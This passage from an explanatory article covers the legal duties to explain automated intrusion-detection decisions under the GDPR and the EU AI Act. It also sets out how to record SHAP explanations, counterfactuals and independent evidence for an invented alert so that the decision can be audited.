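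Where Article 22 does apply, the decision must be necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the ground is a contract or consent, the organisation must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the decision must contain suitable safeguards of its own. A SHAP plot provides none of these grounds or safeguards. It could help a reviewer who has the time and authority to overrule the detector, but Bono's results are a reason for caution when the reviewer sees a plausible explanation first.

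The duty to explain comes mainly from Article 15, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted it in February 2025 in case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the company claims trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

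The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. That is closer to a counterfactual explanation than to a SHAP plot. A customer whose account was suspended would learn little from a bar of 0.34 for flow duration, and a global ranking such as the one Aslam and colleagues publish doesn't explain any individual decision. SHAP values alone don't satisfy Article 22, but they could be part of a lawful explanation if someone translated them into plain language and they matched what the detector had done.

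Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on them on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. They can ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article excludes the high-risk category for critical infrastructure, and the Act's preamble states that components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components of such infrastructure. An ordinary intrusion detector is therefore usually outside Article 86. The article could apply if an employer used a similar system to monitor and evaluate staff behaviour, which is a separate high-risk category.

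In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR and postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Anyone relying on either law should check the text and dates in force.

### What to record about an alert

A record that can withstand an audit or a complaint has to let someone else repeat the explanation and check the decision separately. The invented alert could have this one:

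| Entry | Invented alert |
|---|---|
| Traffic | Flow record with $s=1$ and $l=0$; flow meter version and time limits; hash of the packet capture |
| Detector | Version and preprocessing; score of 1.0; alert threshold of 0.5 |
| Explainer | Exact calculation over all four coalitions, with the attack score as the quantity explained |
| Background data | One quiet flow from a logged-in user; base value of 0.1 |
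| SHAP values and additivity error | 0.7 for $s$ and 0.2 for $l$; error of 0 |
| Stability result | Same values on every run; 0 and 0.4 with the outage flow as background |
| Counterfactual | No alert if the error rate had been 0.44 or lower |
| Independent evidence | Packet capture, server log, outage reports |
| Decision | Action taken, by whom and when, and which explanations that person had viewed |

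For a real CNN or LSTM, the explainer entry should include the library's name and version, the number of coalitions or draws, the random seed, any limit on the number of features kept, and whether the SHAP values are in units of probability, log-odds or raw score. The background entry should include the sample's source, size and hash. The additivity error is worth recording for DeepExplainer, but the spread over repeated runs is more informative for KernelExplainer. Rajhans recommends logging which explanations an analyst opened before acting, which also lets an organisation find out whether people approve alerts without looking at the explanations.

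The independent evidence must come from outside the flow record, because a second explainer, or a second detector trained on the same features, can make the same mistake. For the invented alert, the packet capture can show whether one machine sent thousands of SYN packets and never completed a connection. The server's log can show whether the server had crashed a few minutes earlier. If it had, the failed connections were harmless and the alert was false, although the SHAP values of 0.7 and 0.2 are still correct. Once the analyst records the outcome, the alert becomes one of the investigated cases needed to test whether any pattern of SHAP values separates attacks from false alarms on that network.
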